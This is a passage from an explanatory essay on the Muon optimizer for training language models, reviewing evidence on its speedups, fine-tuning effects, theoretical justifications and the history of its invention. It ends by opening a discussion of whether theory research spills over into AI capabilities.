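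The 0.5% overhead for a model the size of Llama 3 405B is a best case, and real software can be far slower. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *DMuon* that ordinary distributed implementations spend more than twice as long on Muon's update as on computing the loss and its gradient. If the update took exactly twice as long, each Muon step would take nearly three times as long as an AdamW step. Training with Muon would then take about 50% longer than with AdamW, even if it needed only half as many tokens.

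Their own software, DMuon, made whole training steps 1.48 to 3.01 times faster and brought the time per step close to AdamW's. The update alone ran 7 to 163 times faster, which suggests that the software caused most of the slowness. NVIDIA's version gives each chip whole matrices to update, as DeepSeek's does, and sends the new weights to the other chips while the next step is under way.

*Dion3* argues that Moonshot had favourable conditions for Muon. Earlier versions of PyTorch and of NVIDIA's training software Megatron-LM happened to store weights in a way that kept most matrices whole, but newer versions have dropped this layout. Kimi K2 consists mainly of small expert matrices, which take little compute to orthogonalize. Moonshot also divided the model between chips by layer and by expert, so Muon's computation was already spread out. A developer whose model has very large matrices split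 across many chips would need to do more work to get the same benefit.

### Changing the optimizer for fine-tuning

Most openly released models were pretrained with AdamW or a close variant, so fine-tuning one with Muon means switching optimizers after pretraining.

Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, found that switching optimizers between pretraining and fine-tuning does harm. They pretrained two 561-million-weight models, one with each optimizer, and fine-tuned both on Wikipedia articles with each. Each model did better when fine-tuned with the optimizer used to pretrain it. They then fine-tuned Llama 2-7B, which Meta had pretrained with AdamW, on 100,000 mathematics problems. It scored 61.7% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, when fine-tuned with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. With LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a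 small addition to them, it scored 59.6% with either optimizer. Qu and colleagues conclude that a mismatched optimizer disrupts what the model has already learned, and that limiting how much fine-tuning changes the model protects it.

Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with the same model and test in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*. The model scored 50.4% with AdamW and 52.3% with Muon. Both teams tried several learning rates and repeated their runs three times, so careless tuning is not an obvious explanation. But Qu and colleagues trained on one subject at a time, while Zhao and colleagues used a broad mixture of tasks. Zhao and colleagues also found that a model forgets less of its pretraining data if the optimizer stays the same. Training on a broad mixture may restore much of what a mismatched optimizer disrupts, in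 a way that training on narrow data does not.

Their main experiment used models with 1.2 billion weights. Each training step used Muon with a fixed probability and AdamW otherwise. The researchers tried seven probabilities for pretraining and the same seven for fine-tuning, which gave 49 combinations. After subtracting the average effect of each stage, they found no consistent benefit from matching the optimizers across the two stages. When they instead continued training on the original data, a penalty for mismatched optimizers appeared at a shared learning rate but disappeared once they tuned the rate for each combination.

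Those models were trained on only about 20 tokens per weight. Zhao and colleagues also pretrained two models on eight times as much data, and the results fit their conclusion less well.

| Pretraining | Fine-tuned with AdamW | Fine-tuned with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 24 billion tokens | 15.8 | 17.2 |
| Muon, 24 billion tokens | 17.0 | 18.8 |
| AdamW, 193 billion tokens | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| Muon, 193 billion tokens | 24.7 | 27.6 |

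The scores are averages over six benchmarks. After the shorter pretraining, fine-tuning with Muon helped both models about equally. After the longer pretraining, it added 2.9 points to the model pretrained with Muon and nothing to the other. Switching optimizers for fine-tuning may therefore become a disadvantage with longer pretraining, and commercial models train for longer still. However, only the fine-tuning was repeated, so chance differences between the pretrained models could also explain the gap.

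The last two rows are also relevant to Wen and colleagues' finding that Muon no longer improved benchmark scores at 1.2 billion weights and 193 billion tokens. Zhao and colleagues used the same model size, data mixture and AdamW settings. When both models were fine-tuned with AdamW, the one pretrained with Muon scored 2.7 points higher than the one pretrained with AdamW.

### What a saving is worth

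The table shows what three speedups would mean for a $200 million AdamW run, assuming that cost is proportional to compute and that Muon's steps take no longer than AdamW's. The fourth column uses the exponent of −0.05 from above. The last column compares the speedup with the growth in the cost of the largest runs, which Cottier and colleagues estimate at a factor of 2.4 a year.

| Speedup | Cost of reaching the same loss | AdamW budget that $200 million with Muon would match | Reduction in loss for $200 million | Equivalent growth in spending |
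|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $182 million | $220 million | 0.5% | 1.3 months |
| 1.4 | $143 million | $280 million | 1.7% | 4.6 months |
| 2 | $100 million | $400 million | 3.4% | 9.5 months |

Muon also helps developers who are short of training text if it lets them train on fewer tokens. DeepSeek trained its larger V4 model with Muon on 33 trillion tokens. If the speedup applies to tokens at that size, AdamW would have needed 36, 46 or 66 trillion to reach the same loss, depending on the speedup assumed.

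If each Muon step takes 10% longer, the saving falls from $18 million to zero at a speedup of 1.1, from $57 million to $43 million at 1.4, and from $100 million to $90 million at 2.

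## Whether the theory explains why Muon works

The theory of steepest descent offers a simple reason for these savings. Suppose the extra loss from curvature depends on the step's spectral norm. For a given limit on that norm, the step that lowers the loss most has equal singular values, because it moves as far as the limit allows in every direction. AdamW's steps reach the limit in a few dominant directions and move much less in the others.

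This account makes predictions that researchers can test:

- With the factor √(fan-out/fan-in), a learning rate tuned on a narrow model should also suit a wide one.
- For a given gradient, steps closer to UVᵀ should lower the loss more, and steps with unequal singular values should lower it less.
- Muon should do best when a layer's inputs lie mostly along a few directions, and lose its advantage when they spread over many.

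Qiu and colleagues found that learning rates do transfer in this way. But AdamW's learning rate also transfers under muP, so transfer can't explain why Muon is faster. *On the Convergence Analysis of Muon* (2025) contains the prediction about inputs. Its condition implies that Muon should do worse than plain gradient descent on random Gaussian inputs with 784 dimensions and a stable rank of 224. Real data have more low-rank structure, which favours Muon.

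Adam's sign step is also steepest descent, but under the largest-entry norm instead of the spectral norm. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* that the derivation doesn't show why the spectral norm should work better.

### Why momentum comes first

The derivation assumes an exact gradient, but each batch gives only a noisy estimate. In *Denoise First, Orthogonalize Later*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary Muon with two variants, one that orthogonalizes before applying momentum and one without momentum. In runs with a small GPT model and a 350-million-parameter LLaMA model, ordinary Muon had the lowest loss throughout.

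The order of momentum and orthogonalization matters even for a 1 × 1 matrix, where orthogonalizing returns the sign of the entry. If the true gradient is 0.1 and the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the batch gradients are 1.1 and −0.9. Their signs average to zero, so orthogonalizing first destroys the signal. Applying momentum first, with β = 0.95, reduces the standard deviation of the noise to about 0.16, and the sign of the average is then right nearly three quarters of the time.

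For larger matrices, Li, Zhang and colleagues model the gradient as a persistent signal in a few fixed directions plus fresh noise. They prove that momentum shrinks the noise by a factor of at least about (2T − 1)^(1/4), where T = 1/(1 − β). This minimum is about 2.5 for β = 0.95. When they froze a partly trained GPT model and fed its batch gradients through the momentum formula, the noise fell by more than the minimum.

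These results are compatible with steepest descent, which specifies the step for a given gradient but not how to estimate that gradient. But they show that orthogonalization alone doesn't explain Muon's performance. Several convergence proofs for Muon give guarantees that get worse with heavy momentum, which works best in practice.

### Variance adaptation

AdamW deals with noise in another way. If its two averages cover the same period, its step for each weight is the sign of the average gradient multiplied by

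1/√(1 + (noise/average)²)

If the noise in a gradient entry is three times the entry's average, Adam shrinks the step for that entry to 32% of full size. Muon has no such mechanism because it doesn't track how much each entry varies.

Frans, Abbeel and Levine (2025), in *What Really Matters in Matrix-Whitening Optimizers?*, separated the effect of this variance adaptation from that of equalizing singular values. They trained a GPT-2-type model with 162 million weights for 10,000 steps with each optimizer, tuning its learning rate, weight decay and averaging periods separately. The table pairs optimizers that differ mainly in variance adaptation. SPlus takes sign steps along axes like SOAP's, and AdaMuon rescales the entries of Muon's step after orthogonalization.

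| Without variance adaptation | Final loss | With variance adaptation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signum | 3.006 | Adam | 2.982 |
| SPlus | 2.962 | SOAP | 2.946 |
| Muon | 2.964 | AdaMuon | 2.950 |

Variance adaptation lowered the loss in every pair. It lowered Muon's loss by 0.014, which is almost as large as Muon's advantage over Adam, 0.018. But comparing Muon with Adam understates the value of orthogonalization, because Adam has variance adaptation and Muon doesn't. Signum also lacks variance adaptation, and its loss is 0.042 higher than Muon's.

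The comparison with SOAP is less favourable to the theory. Frans and colleagues measured the ratio of the largest to the average singular value of each step, which was close to 1 for Muon, between 2 and 3 for SOAP and about 12 for Adam. SOAP therefore follows the spectral steepest-descent direction less exactly than Muon, yet it reached a lower loss. Running more Newton-Schulz iterations in Muon did not close the gap. Frans and colleagues conclude that the spectral account is incomplete rather than wrong.

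An optimizer can also adapt to variance while keeping the singular values equal. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (Li, Fan and Li, 2026) describes a version called Muon-VS, which divides each entry of the momentum by the estimated noise in that entry and then orthogonalizes the result. On a 1.2-billion-weight model, it reached Muon's final loss 1.33 times as fast, measured in steps. Because orthogonalization comes last, the improvement must come from a better choice of directions rather than from smaller steps where the gradient is noisy. This result refines the steepest-descent account, although Muon-VS has to store a second value for each weight.

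### Lower curvature along Muon's steps

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Muon Outperforms Adam*, compared Muon and Adam at equal validation loss in a GPT model with 124 million weights. They separately measured the fall in loss predicted by the gradient and the penalty for curvature. The predicted falls were similar, and so were the Frobenius norms of the steps, but the curvature along Adam's steps was on average 1.76 times as high as along Muon's.

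Their explanation is that the gradient is largest in the directions where the loss curves most. Suppose one direction has gradient 5 and curvature 100, and nine others have gradient 1 and curvature 1. With the best step size for each method, the loss falls by

gradient descent: (5² + 9·1²)² / (2·(5²·100 + 9·1²·1)) ≈ 0.23

Muon: (5 + 9·1)² / (2·(100 + 9·1)) ≈ 0.90

Gradient descent has to take a small step because most of its movement is in the steep direction. Muon moves equally in all ten directions, so it makes more progress in the gentle ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues' 2026 paper proves that Muon reaches a lower loss than gradient descent in a model with two levels of curvature, provided the steep directions are few and steep enough. If a tenth of the directions are steep, as here, their curvature must be more than 9 times that of the others and their gradient less than 9 times as large.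 The proof doesn't cover Adam, although Adam behaved much like gradient descent on these simplified problems.

Unbalanced data increase the difference. The same researchers trained a 9-million-weight model on an artificial language. As they made the common words more dominant, the gap between Adam's and Muon's curvature grew from 0.63 to 1.13 times Muon's curvature on the least skewed data.

This evidence supports the direction of the spectral account's prediction but not its size. In Frans and colleagues' measurements, the largest singular value of Adam's update is about 12 times the average, so its square is between 12 and 144 times the mean square. At equal Frobenius norms, a penalty proportional to the squared spectral norm would therefore be 12 to 144 times as high for Adam as for Muon. The measured ratio is 1.76. It comes from a different small GPT model, but the gap is too wide for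 the difference in models to matter much. The worst case that the spectral norm bounds is evidently rare.

Training with Muon may also partly cause the lower curvature. Each optimizer followed its own training path, and Islamov and colleagues found that curvature adjusts to the optimizer and learning rate.

### Do the singular values have to be equal?

If directions differ so much in curvature, equal steps are unlikely to be ideal. Weijie Su's *Isotropic Curvature Model for Understanding Deep Learning Optimization* (2025) examines this question by assuming that curvature depends only on how far a step moves a layer's output, not on the direction. If the curvature penalty grows with the square of that distance, the best step is the gradient. If the penalty grows faster, the best step has more even singular values than the gradient, but they become equal only if the penalty jumps abruptly.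 In GPT-2, Su found a typical exponent of about 2.2 for larger movements, which supports making the singular values somewhat more even but not full orthogonalization.

*When Is Muon Optimal?* (2026) found that this justification generally fails if inputs vary in length, even slightly. Muon's direction does follow from a worst-case version, in which the step is chosen for the least favourable distribution of input directions. This version is close to the original argument for the spectral norm, and suggests that Muon's step is a cautious choice rather than the best one for typical data.

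Experiments with unequal singular values have produced conflicting results. The table shows how far each method moves along a direction with a hundredth of the strongest direction's momentum, relative to how far it moves along the strongest direction.

| Method | Movement along the weak direction | Result compared with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | Much worse |
| HTMuon | 0.56 | Slightly to clearly better |
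| Muon | 1 | – |
| Freon, c = 2/3 | 4.6 | About equal |
| SAMuon-lite, γ = 5 | 5 | Better |
| Kaon | Random | About equal |

Pang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *HTMuon*, raise each singular value to the power 0.125, whereas Muon sets it to 1. They argue that weak directions contain mostly noise, so Muon gives them too much weight. HTMuon lowered the loss by 0.03 at 60 million parameters and 0.05 at 135 million, but by only 0.001 at 350 million. They found that exact orthogonalization did worse than the usual Newton-Schulz approximation with the same settings, which contradicts the theory's prediction. HTMuon itself is compatible with steepest descent, because its step is the best one under a different norm.

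In *Spectral Allocation*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) recommend the opposite correction. They took momentum matrices from partly trained GPT models, moved the weights along one singular direction at a time, and estimated the best step size on text not used for the gradient. The best step was about the size of Muon's for the strongest direction, but several times as large for most of the others. One steep direction therefore limits Muon's learning rate, and the rest could move further. Their optimizer, SAMuon, keeps the strongest direction at Muon's scale and enlarges the others. On models with 124 million to a billion weights, SAMuon needed 13.3% to 24.0% fewer tokens than Muon. A simpler version, SAMuon-lite, saved almost as much.

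Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) challenge the theory most directly in *Muon is Not That Special*. They prove that if a norm depends only on singular values, steepest descent under it can never move further along a weaker direction than along a stronger one. The optimizers Freon and SAMuon can move further along weaker directions, and no such norm can justify those updates. Freon multiplies the gradient by (GGᵀ)^(−c), which gives SGD at c = 0 and Muon at c = ½. On GPT-2, the best values of c were between ½ and 1, though they varied between batches and a wide range worked about equally well.

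Kaon, a deliberately absurd optimizer that replaces the singular values with pseudorandom numbers, closely matched Muon on small GPT models. If those numbers were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a Kaon step would achieve half of Muon's first-order fall at the same spectral norm. With the best step size, the quadratic model would predict a quarter of Muon's total fall. Kaon's result shows that the singular values needn't be equal within each step. But the numbers change unpredictably from step to step, so each direction still moves by a similar amount over many steps. Freon's results are harder to reconcile with the theory because its steps systematically favour weak directions.

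Restraining the strongest directions isn't enough to match Muon. When Shumaylov and colleagues removed the largest singular values from SGD's steps, training improved but remained worse than with Muon. Based on a simplified model with random features, they attribute Muon's success to step sizes that stay close to the best value for the direction of its update.

Steps can also be uneven between the rows of a matrix. An exactly orthogonalized square matrix has rows of length 1, but five Newton-Schulz iterations can leave the rows more uneven than they were before. Muon+ adds a step that rescales the rows or columns to equal length. *Muon+* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss 0.07 lower than Muon's for a 124-million-weight GPT model and 0.04 lower for a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model. For square matrices, the rescaling partly corrects the approximation, which agrees with the theory.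 For other shapes, even exact orthogonalization leaves the rows or columns uneven, and rescaling still helps. The paper also proves that uneven updates reduce the guaranteed decrease in loss if the parts of a matrix with larger gradients also have higher curvature. A single limit on the spectral norm does not account for such differences between parts of a matrix.

### Learning rare facts

Another explanation is that Muon helps a model learn rare facts. Suppose a weight matrix stores facts by turning a vector for "the United Nations headquarters is located in" into a vector for "New York City". If the vectors for different facts are perpendicular, each fact has its own singular direction in the gradient, with a singular value proportional to how often the fact appears. Gradient descent then learns a fact seen 99 times much faster than one seen once, while Muon learns both at the same rate.

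Adam's behaviour depends on how the vectors line up with the individual weights. The earlier 2 × 2 gradient, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), could represent one fact along (1, 1) and another, a third as common, along (1, −1). The sign step updates only the common fact. If each fact instead had its own coordinate, the sign step would update both equally. Wang, Zhang and colleagues' 2025 paper proves this contrast more generally, for a one-layer model with many facts.

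The paper also describes a 160-million-weight model trained to answer questions about more than 200,000 fictional people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. The model learned about the frequently mentioned people quickly with both Muon and Adam, but it learned about the rarely mentioned ones much faster with Muon.

To find out where Muon helps, they trained on web text using Muon for some matrices and Adam for the rest. Using Muon only for the attention value and output matrices and the feed-forward layers, where earlier work had located stored facts, gave 94% of the improvement in loss they got from using it for all the matrices tested. Using it only for queries and keys gave 9%. The total gap in loss between Adam and Muon was 0.36, about 20 times the gap in Frans and colleagues' tuned comparison. A poor setting for Adam may have inflated it, though the set-ups and data also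 differed.

This explanation requires the step to have equal singular values, but it doesn't depend on steepest descent being the reason for choosing them. It also implies that the benefit should vary with the task. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from proofs and controlled experiments on simple matrix problems. It finds that Muon isn't better everywhere, but that steps with equal singular values can help when many directions need to remain active. Muon also makes the singular values of the trained weights more even, and researchers disagree about whether this is desirable. Wang and colleagues regard it as a sign of richer features, while Pang and colleagues cite a theory that well-trained networks have very uneven singular values.

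### Overshooting, and limits on the weights

Unlike gradient descent's steps, Muon's don't shrink when the gradient does. For the loss ½w², a Muon step is ±η, so with η = 0.1, a weight at 0.05 jumps to −0.05 and back until η changes.

*Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies this behaviour in a "river valley", a loss landscape with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. In its simplified model, Muon advances steadily along the floor while gradient descent slows down, but Muon overshoots near the solution unless the learning rate falls. On a tiny dataset of Shakespeare, Muon with a constant learning rate improved rapidly for 500 steps and then stalled at a fairly high loss. Switching to AdamW late in training helped.

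The full steepest-descent step shrinks near a minimum because it is proportional to the gradient's dual norm. Muon leaves out that factor, so it overshoots. Developers already compensate by lowering the learning rate towards the end of a run.

Chen, Li and Liu showed that Muon with weight decay limits each matrix's spectral norm, and other researchers have proved that Muon favours solutions that separate classes by a wide margin relative to the spectral norm. Keeping the weights small is another proposed explanation for why Muon works, but it can't be the main source of the speedup, because the original Muon had no weight decay and still set speed records. The limit on the spectral norm comes from combining spectral steps with weight decay, so it neither supports nor contradicts the curvature argument.

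### A good method for the wrong reason

A theory can lead to a good method even if its assumptions are partly wrong, because different assumptions can lead to the same update. Steepest descent under the spectral norm, Shampoo without its memory of past gradients, and a rule that perpendicular facts should be learned at equal speed all give the update UVᵀ. Muon's success is evidence for all three ideas, but it can't distinguish between them. Only tests on variants of Muon for which they predict different results can, and in those tests the prediction that equal singular values are best has mostly failed.

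A theory also only has to be roughly right to suggest an effective optimizer, because many ways of shrinking the dominant directions relative to the weak ones perform about as well as Muon. Tuning then corrects some of the theory's errors. For example, Large and colleagues' curvature bound could be wrong by a factor of thousands, but a developer who tunes the learning rate never uses the bound.

The muP rules may be a similar case. They help learning rates transfer, but if Kosson and colleagues are right, this is mostly not for the reason Yang and Hu's theory gives.

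## What the theory contributed to Muon's invention

A theory can lead to Muon's invention even if it is partly wrong about why Muon works. Dated papers, code and contest records from the people involved are consistent on most of the sequence of events, but the participants differ slightly over how much of Muon came from a theory paper.

### From spectral descent to the first record

Three groups came close to Muon's update step before 2023. Carlson and colleagues proposed spectral descent, the developers of Shampoo extended an older optimizer from convex theory, and Tuddenham and two co-authors proposed Orthogonal-SGDM.

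| Date | Work | What it had of Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Spectral descent | Orthogonalized gradients, no momentum |
| 2018 | Shampoo | The same step as a special case |
| 2022 | Orthogonal-SGDM | Orthogonalization, then momentum |
| October 2023 | Spectral condition | The size of the step |
| May 2024 | Modular norm | One norm for all layers |
| September 2024 | *Old Optimizer, New Norm* | Shampoo as spectral descent, and a fast way to compute the step |
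| 4 October 2024 | First Muon speed record | Momentum, then Newton-Schulz iteration |
| Late October 2024 | *Modular Duality* | A general theory that includes Muon's step |
| December 2024 | Muon blog post | The full description |

Carlson and colleagues already had much of the idea behind Muon, including a fast approximation, and they also tried a hybrid with RMSprop, a forerunner of Adam. Orthogonal-SGDM later used the slow, exact decomposition instead. It performed worse than well-tuned SGD with momentum in its inventors' own best set-up, and Jordan and colleagues suggest that this may be why nobody had cited the paper before their post did. The post did not discuss Carlson and colleagues' work until July 2025, so Jordan may not have known about it when designing Muon. Bernstein and Newhouse did know about it, and they built on it in 2024.

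*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), the page that introduces the speedrun's code, dates the first Muon record to 4 October and credits it to Jordan and Bernstein. The record cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, a factor of 1.26. A week later, Jordan and Vlado Boza brought it down to 22.3 minutes. The Muon post dates the switch from AdamW to 15 October and gives a factor of 1.35, but it also cites Jordan's public announcement of the optimizer from 4 October.

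*Modular Duality* came too late to have inspired Muon. In it, Bernstein and Newhouse already cite the speed record as evidence that their approach works.

### Who proposed what

Bernstein and Newhouse clearly deserve the credit for bringing Newton-Schulz iteration to Muon. In an appendix to *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, they listed every way they knew of computing Shampoo's step without its memory of past gradients. One was Newton-Schulz iteration, which repeatedly replaces each singular value x with 1.5x − 0.5x³. They had adapted it from a formula in a 2008 textbook, and learned after posting the paper that mathematicians had published the same iteration around 1970.

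Bernstein sent Jordan a draft, which Jordan says prompted the experiments with Newton-Schulz iteration. Jordan adds that with an exact decomposition, Muon "would have been too slow to be useful". BlinkDL's *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV* contains a November 2024 copy of Jordan's page with nearly the same wording, so Jordan gave this account within seven weeks of the first record, before Muon was famous enough for the credit to matter much.

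It is less clear who proposed orthogonalization. In print, the idea goes back to Carlson and colleagues. In *Modular Duality*, Bernstein and Newhouse write that their workshop paper "communicated the method" to Jordan, meaning a duality map computed with Newton-Schulz iteration, which includes orthogonalization. Jordan's page credits them with the iteration and with the link between Shampoo and spectral descent. According to the page, the draft led to experiments with Newton-Schulz "as the orthogonalization method for this optimizer". That could mean Jordan was already trying to orthogonalize updates and needed a faster way, or that the whole plan began with the draft.

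The Muon post adds that Bernstein had been writing on X about steepest descent under the spectral norm for several months before Muon. Jordan could therefore have gotten the idea from Bernstein in at least two ways, and these accounts mention no other source. Bernstein is the most likely source, though Jordan never says so explicitly.

This is at most a mild dispute. Newhouse and Bernstein are the last two of the Muon post's seven co-authors, and they thank Jordan in both of their own papers. Bernstein also helped with the engineering by pointing out that an early version of Jordan's polynomial could be tuned further and by finding, at the same time as Jiacheng You, an order for the matrix multiplications that needs less compute. But because Bernstein and Newhouse co-wrote the post, it is not an independent judgement of their contributions.

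### The case for theory

Muon differs from AdamW mainly in the direction of its steps, as the mathematician Crawshaw explains in the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026). Theory had specified that direction in advance. At the end of *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, Bernstein and Newhouse wrote that they believed choosing the right norms could make training faster, and the first record came within days of the paper's release. Jordan, who has good reason to stress the contest, agrees that the optimizer depended on the iteration in their appendix.

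Several bodies of theory contributed to Muon, to different degrees. The direction UVᵀ comes from steepest descent under the spectral norm, which Carlson and colleagues had worked out eight years before the spectral condition. The fast iteration comes from numerical linear algebra. Neither depends on how features change in very wide networks. The muP line of work contributed the factor √(fan-out/fan-in) and an argument for measuring hidden layers by the spectral norm. The factor is the part of Muon that most clearly comes from feature-learning theory, but Jordan's code applies it only in part, and Muon's largest users, Moonshot and DeepSeek, replaced it.

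The two are connected through Bernstein, a co-author of the spectral condition, the modular norm and *Old Optimizer, New Norm*.

### The case for the contest

Yaroslav Bulatov, a machine-learning researcher, argued in June 2026 that fast public benchmarking led to Muon's discovery. There are good reasons to agree. Orthogonalized updates had been in the literature since 2015, but hardly anyone used them. The difference in 2024 was that Jordan could quickly test many versions against a strong baseline. At the old record of 3.3 seconds per run, a thousand CIFAR-10 training runs take 55 minutes on one A100.

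According to Jordan, such experiments determined the kind of momentum and its place before orthogonalization, the degree and coefficients of the polynomial, and the use of 16-bit arithmetic. Boza's experiments added the separate treatment of queries, keys and values. The blogger varunneal writes that Muon was developed in the NanoGPT speedrun, but Jordan traces many of its design choices to the CIFAR-10 contest, which was also a speed contest. varunneal also quotes Jordan as saying "I only trust speedruns" about papers on new optimizers.

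The polynomial probably mattered less than its fame suggests. Muon's version raises a singular value from 0.01 to 0.70 in five iterations of three matrix multiplications each, or 15 in total. The cubic from the appendix needs eleven iterations to reach 0.72, but each takes only two multiplications, for a total of 22. At the speedrun's width of 768 and batch of 524,288 tokens, using the cubic would raise orthogonalization's share of the training arithmetic from about 0.7% to 1.1%.

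Muon's extra work took more time at first. On 18 October, Jordan spread this work over the eight chips and cut the record from 15.2 minutes to 13.1. If each chip had been doing all of it before, it took about a sixth of the run. With the cubic, the first record would then have been about 27 minutes instead of 24.9, still well below AdamW's 31.4. This rough estimate assumes that the cubic trains the network equally well, but it suggests that the tuned coefficients improved Muon without being essential to it.

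The order of momentum and orthogonalization looks more important, given Orthogonal-SGDM's poor results and the later tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues. The contest settled which should come first, a question that the steepest-descent argument leaves open.

The contest also persuaded people. Orthogonal-SGDM's paper went uncited for two years, whereas other researchers were setting records with Muon within weeks.

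However, a contest can only test the ideas people bring to it. The AdamW record of 31.4 minutes stood from 6 June to 4 October 2024, and Muon beat it only after Bernstein's draft arrived. This is weak evidence, because four months is not long and few people were competing yet. But the timing is more consistent with the contest needing a good candidate from outside than with it producing Muon on its own.

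### The case for Shampoo

Zachary Nado, a co-author of the paper behind the AlgoPerf competition, raised another reading in the exchange with Bulatov, that Muon is a simplified Shampoo. This is hard to deny mathematically, because the two differ only in Shampoo's memory of past gradients, Muon's momentum and the way they compute the step. Jordan and colleagues make the same point in their post.

The history also supports Nado's reading. The appendix that led Jordan to Newton-Schulz iteration is titled "Computational Strategies for Shampoo". A variant of Shampoo had just won its track in AlgoPerf, so there was already good evidence that optimizers that treat weights as matrices could train networks quickly. Anil (2026), a co-author of a 2020 paper on running Shampoo at scale, refers to the "Shampoo family (renamed to Muon and friends)".

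On this view, neither the spectral norm nor the speedrun was essential, because Shampoo's developers had found the right kind of step in 2018 and Muon reduced the computation it required.

However, the simplification is obvious only in hindsight. For six years, people who worked on Shampoo mostly kept and improved its memory of past gradients, for example by replacing sums with running averages. They computed the matrix roots in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, which is slow on current chips. Shampoo's original derivation was about the memory, so removing it would have looked harmful. Bernstein and Newhouse gave a reason to think that the method would still be useful without it. Anil's own post about "Shampoo with no accumulation" dates from 20 October 2024, sixteen days after Jordan's announcement.

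Shampoo is an ancestor of Muon, but the documented route from one to the other runs through the theory paper. Nado's account and the theoretical one are more compatible than they seem, and differ mainly over whether the credit belongs to Shampoo itself or to the people who explained what it was doing.

### Would Muon have appeared anyway?

The answer depends on which papers one removes.

Without Bernstein and Newhouse's *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, Muon seems unlikely to have appeared in October 2024. Jordan would have needed both a reason to orthogonalize and a fast way to do it. Existing Shampoo code contained another iteration that can be adapted to orthogonalize a matrix, but Jordan found it too slow because it needed at least 32-bit precision. The right formula had been in a textbook since 2008, but nobody had built a widely used optimizer with it.

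Without the theory, something like Muon would probably still have appeared, but later. Two groups had already proposed orthogonalized updates independently of the muP line of work, and Shampoo's win was drawing attention to matrix methods. Jordan's page links to a version of the speedrun code for SOAP, Shampoo's descendant. A contestant running SOAP or Shampoo has a strong incentive to make the matrix calculations faster, and dropping the accumulated gradient statistics is one way to do that. SOAP itself might also have taken the records, and developers might then have obtained a similar speedup while using more memory. Any estimate of the delay, whether six months or five years, is a guess. The nine years after Carlson's papers suggest a long delay, but for nearly all of that time there was no NanoGPT speedrun to test the idea in.

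As far as the mathematics goes, Jordan could have developed Muon from *Old Optimizer, New Norm* without the earlier papers on the spectral condition and the modular norm. The proof that Shampoo without memory takes the step UVᵀ is a few lines of algebra. The paper's case for the spectral norm rests on a bound for a single linear layer, in the style of Carlson and colleagues. The iteration works on any matrix and has nothing to do with width.

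It is much harder to say whether *Old Optimizer, New Norm* would have existed without them. In it, Bernstein and Newhouse present the modular norm as a possible way to choose norms systematically, and they use it to combine the layers of a network. In *Modular Duality*, they say that they developed many of the ideas with Tim Large, the first author of the modular norm paper. Someone who had not spent the previous years measuring weight changes in the spectral norm might well have had no reason to look at Shampoo that way. This account is plausible, but the papers contain no direct test of it.

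The record shows that Muon drew directly on one theory paper for the fast iteration and for the argument that the step was worth computing. It also shows that experiments settled how to use the step with noisy gradients. The evidence for the wider claim, that research on feature learning produced Muon, is that the same researcher worked on both and that the earlier work probably led to the later. That is enough to call feature-learning theory part of Muon's history, but not a necessary part.

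## The argument that theory becomes capability, tested on muP and Muon

Anyone who worries about capability spillovers can point to muP and Muon as examples. The argument has five premises:

1. The research aimed at understanding how networks learn.
2. The practical method depended on that research.
3. Leading AI developers adopted the method.
4. The method gave them a material gain.
5. Research on learning that people do for the sake of safety will follow the same course.

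The researchers' aims matter because when people set out to build a faster optimizer and succeed, the result is an ordinary engineering success and weak evidence about the side effects of research with other goals.

### What the researchers wanted

muP began as an attempt at understanding. Yang and Hu tell the history of the Tensor Programs series in an appendix to their 2020 paper. The framework dates from February 2019, and its main use at first was to extend two existing theories of infinitely wide networks to more architectures. By April 2019 it was clear that the same technique could describe whole training runs, including runs in which the features change. Yang first wrote three papers to make the mathematics easier to use, and only then came the "payoffs". Yang and Hu counted their own theoretical paper as the first of these, so the word did not yet mean cheaper training.

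The practical aim became prominent in 2022 with *Tensor Programs V*, which is written for practitioners, comes with a free software package, and presents muTransfer as "the first major practical payoff" of six earlier theoretical papers. This fits the definition of a spillover, although Yang, one of the theorists, also led the work of turning the theory into a method.

The 2023 spectral-condition paper had both theoretical and practical aims. Yang and colleagues write that few people understood the principles behind muP, and that they want to give readers "a solid conceptual understanding". But they also open with the push to train ever larger networks, offer their condition as a rule for setting up new systems, and point out that anyone designing an optimizer needs a measure of distance between weights. Yang was by then at xAI, which developed Grok and had an obvious use for such a rule.

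The work closest to Muon had an openly practical aim. Bernstein and Newhouse begin *Modular Duality* by saying that they want a theory for designing training algorithms, which they hope will lead to "fast and scalable optimizers". That paper came out after Muon, but *Old Optimizer, New Norm* had already expressed a similar hope. Muon's speed is therefore a result these theorists were seeking. It could be called a spillover only from the feature-learning papers, which contributed to Muon less directly.

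The introductions to *Tensor Programs V*, the spectral-condition paper and *Modular Duality* don't mention safety.

### Whether the methods needed the theory

The muP rules came directly from the infinite-width calculations. Finding them by trial and error would have required a large search. Under Adam, a developer has to decide how the initial variance and learning rate should change with width for each of the input, hidden and output layers. If each of these six settings has three plausible exponents, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and each needs testing at several widths. A determined team could run that search on small models, but it would first need a reason to suspect that different layers require different rules.

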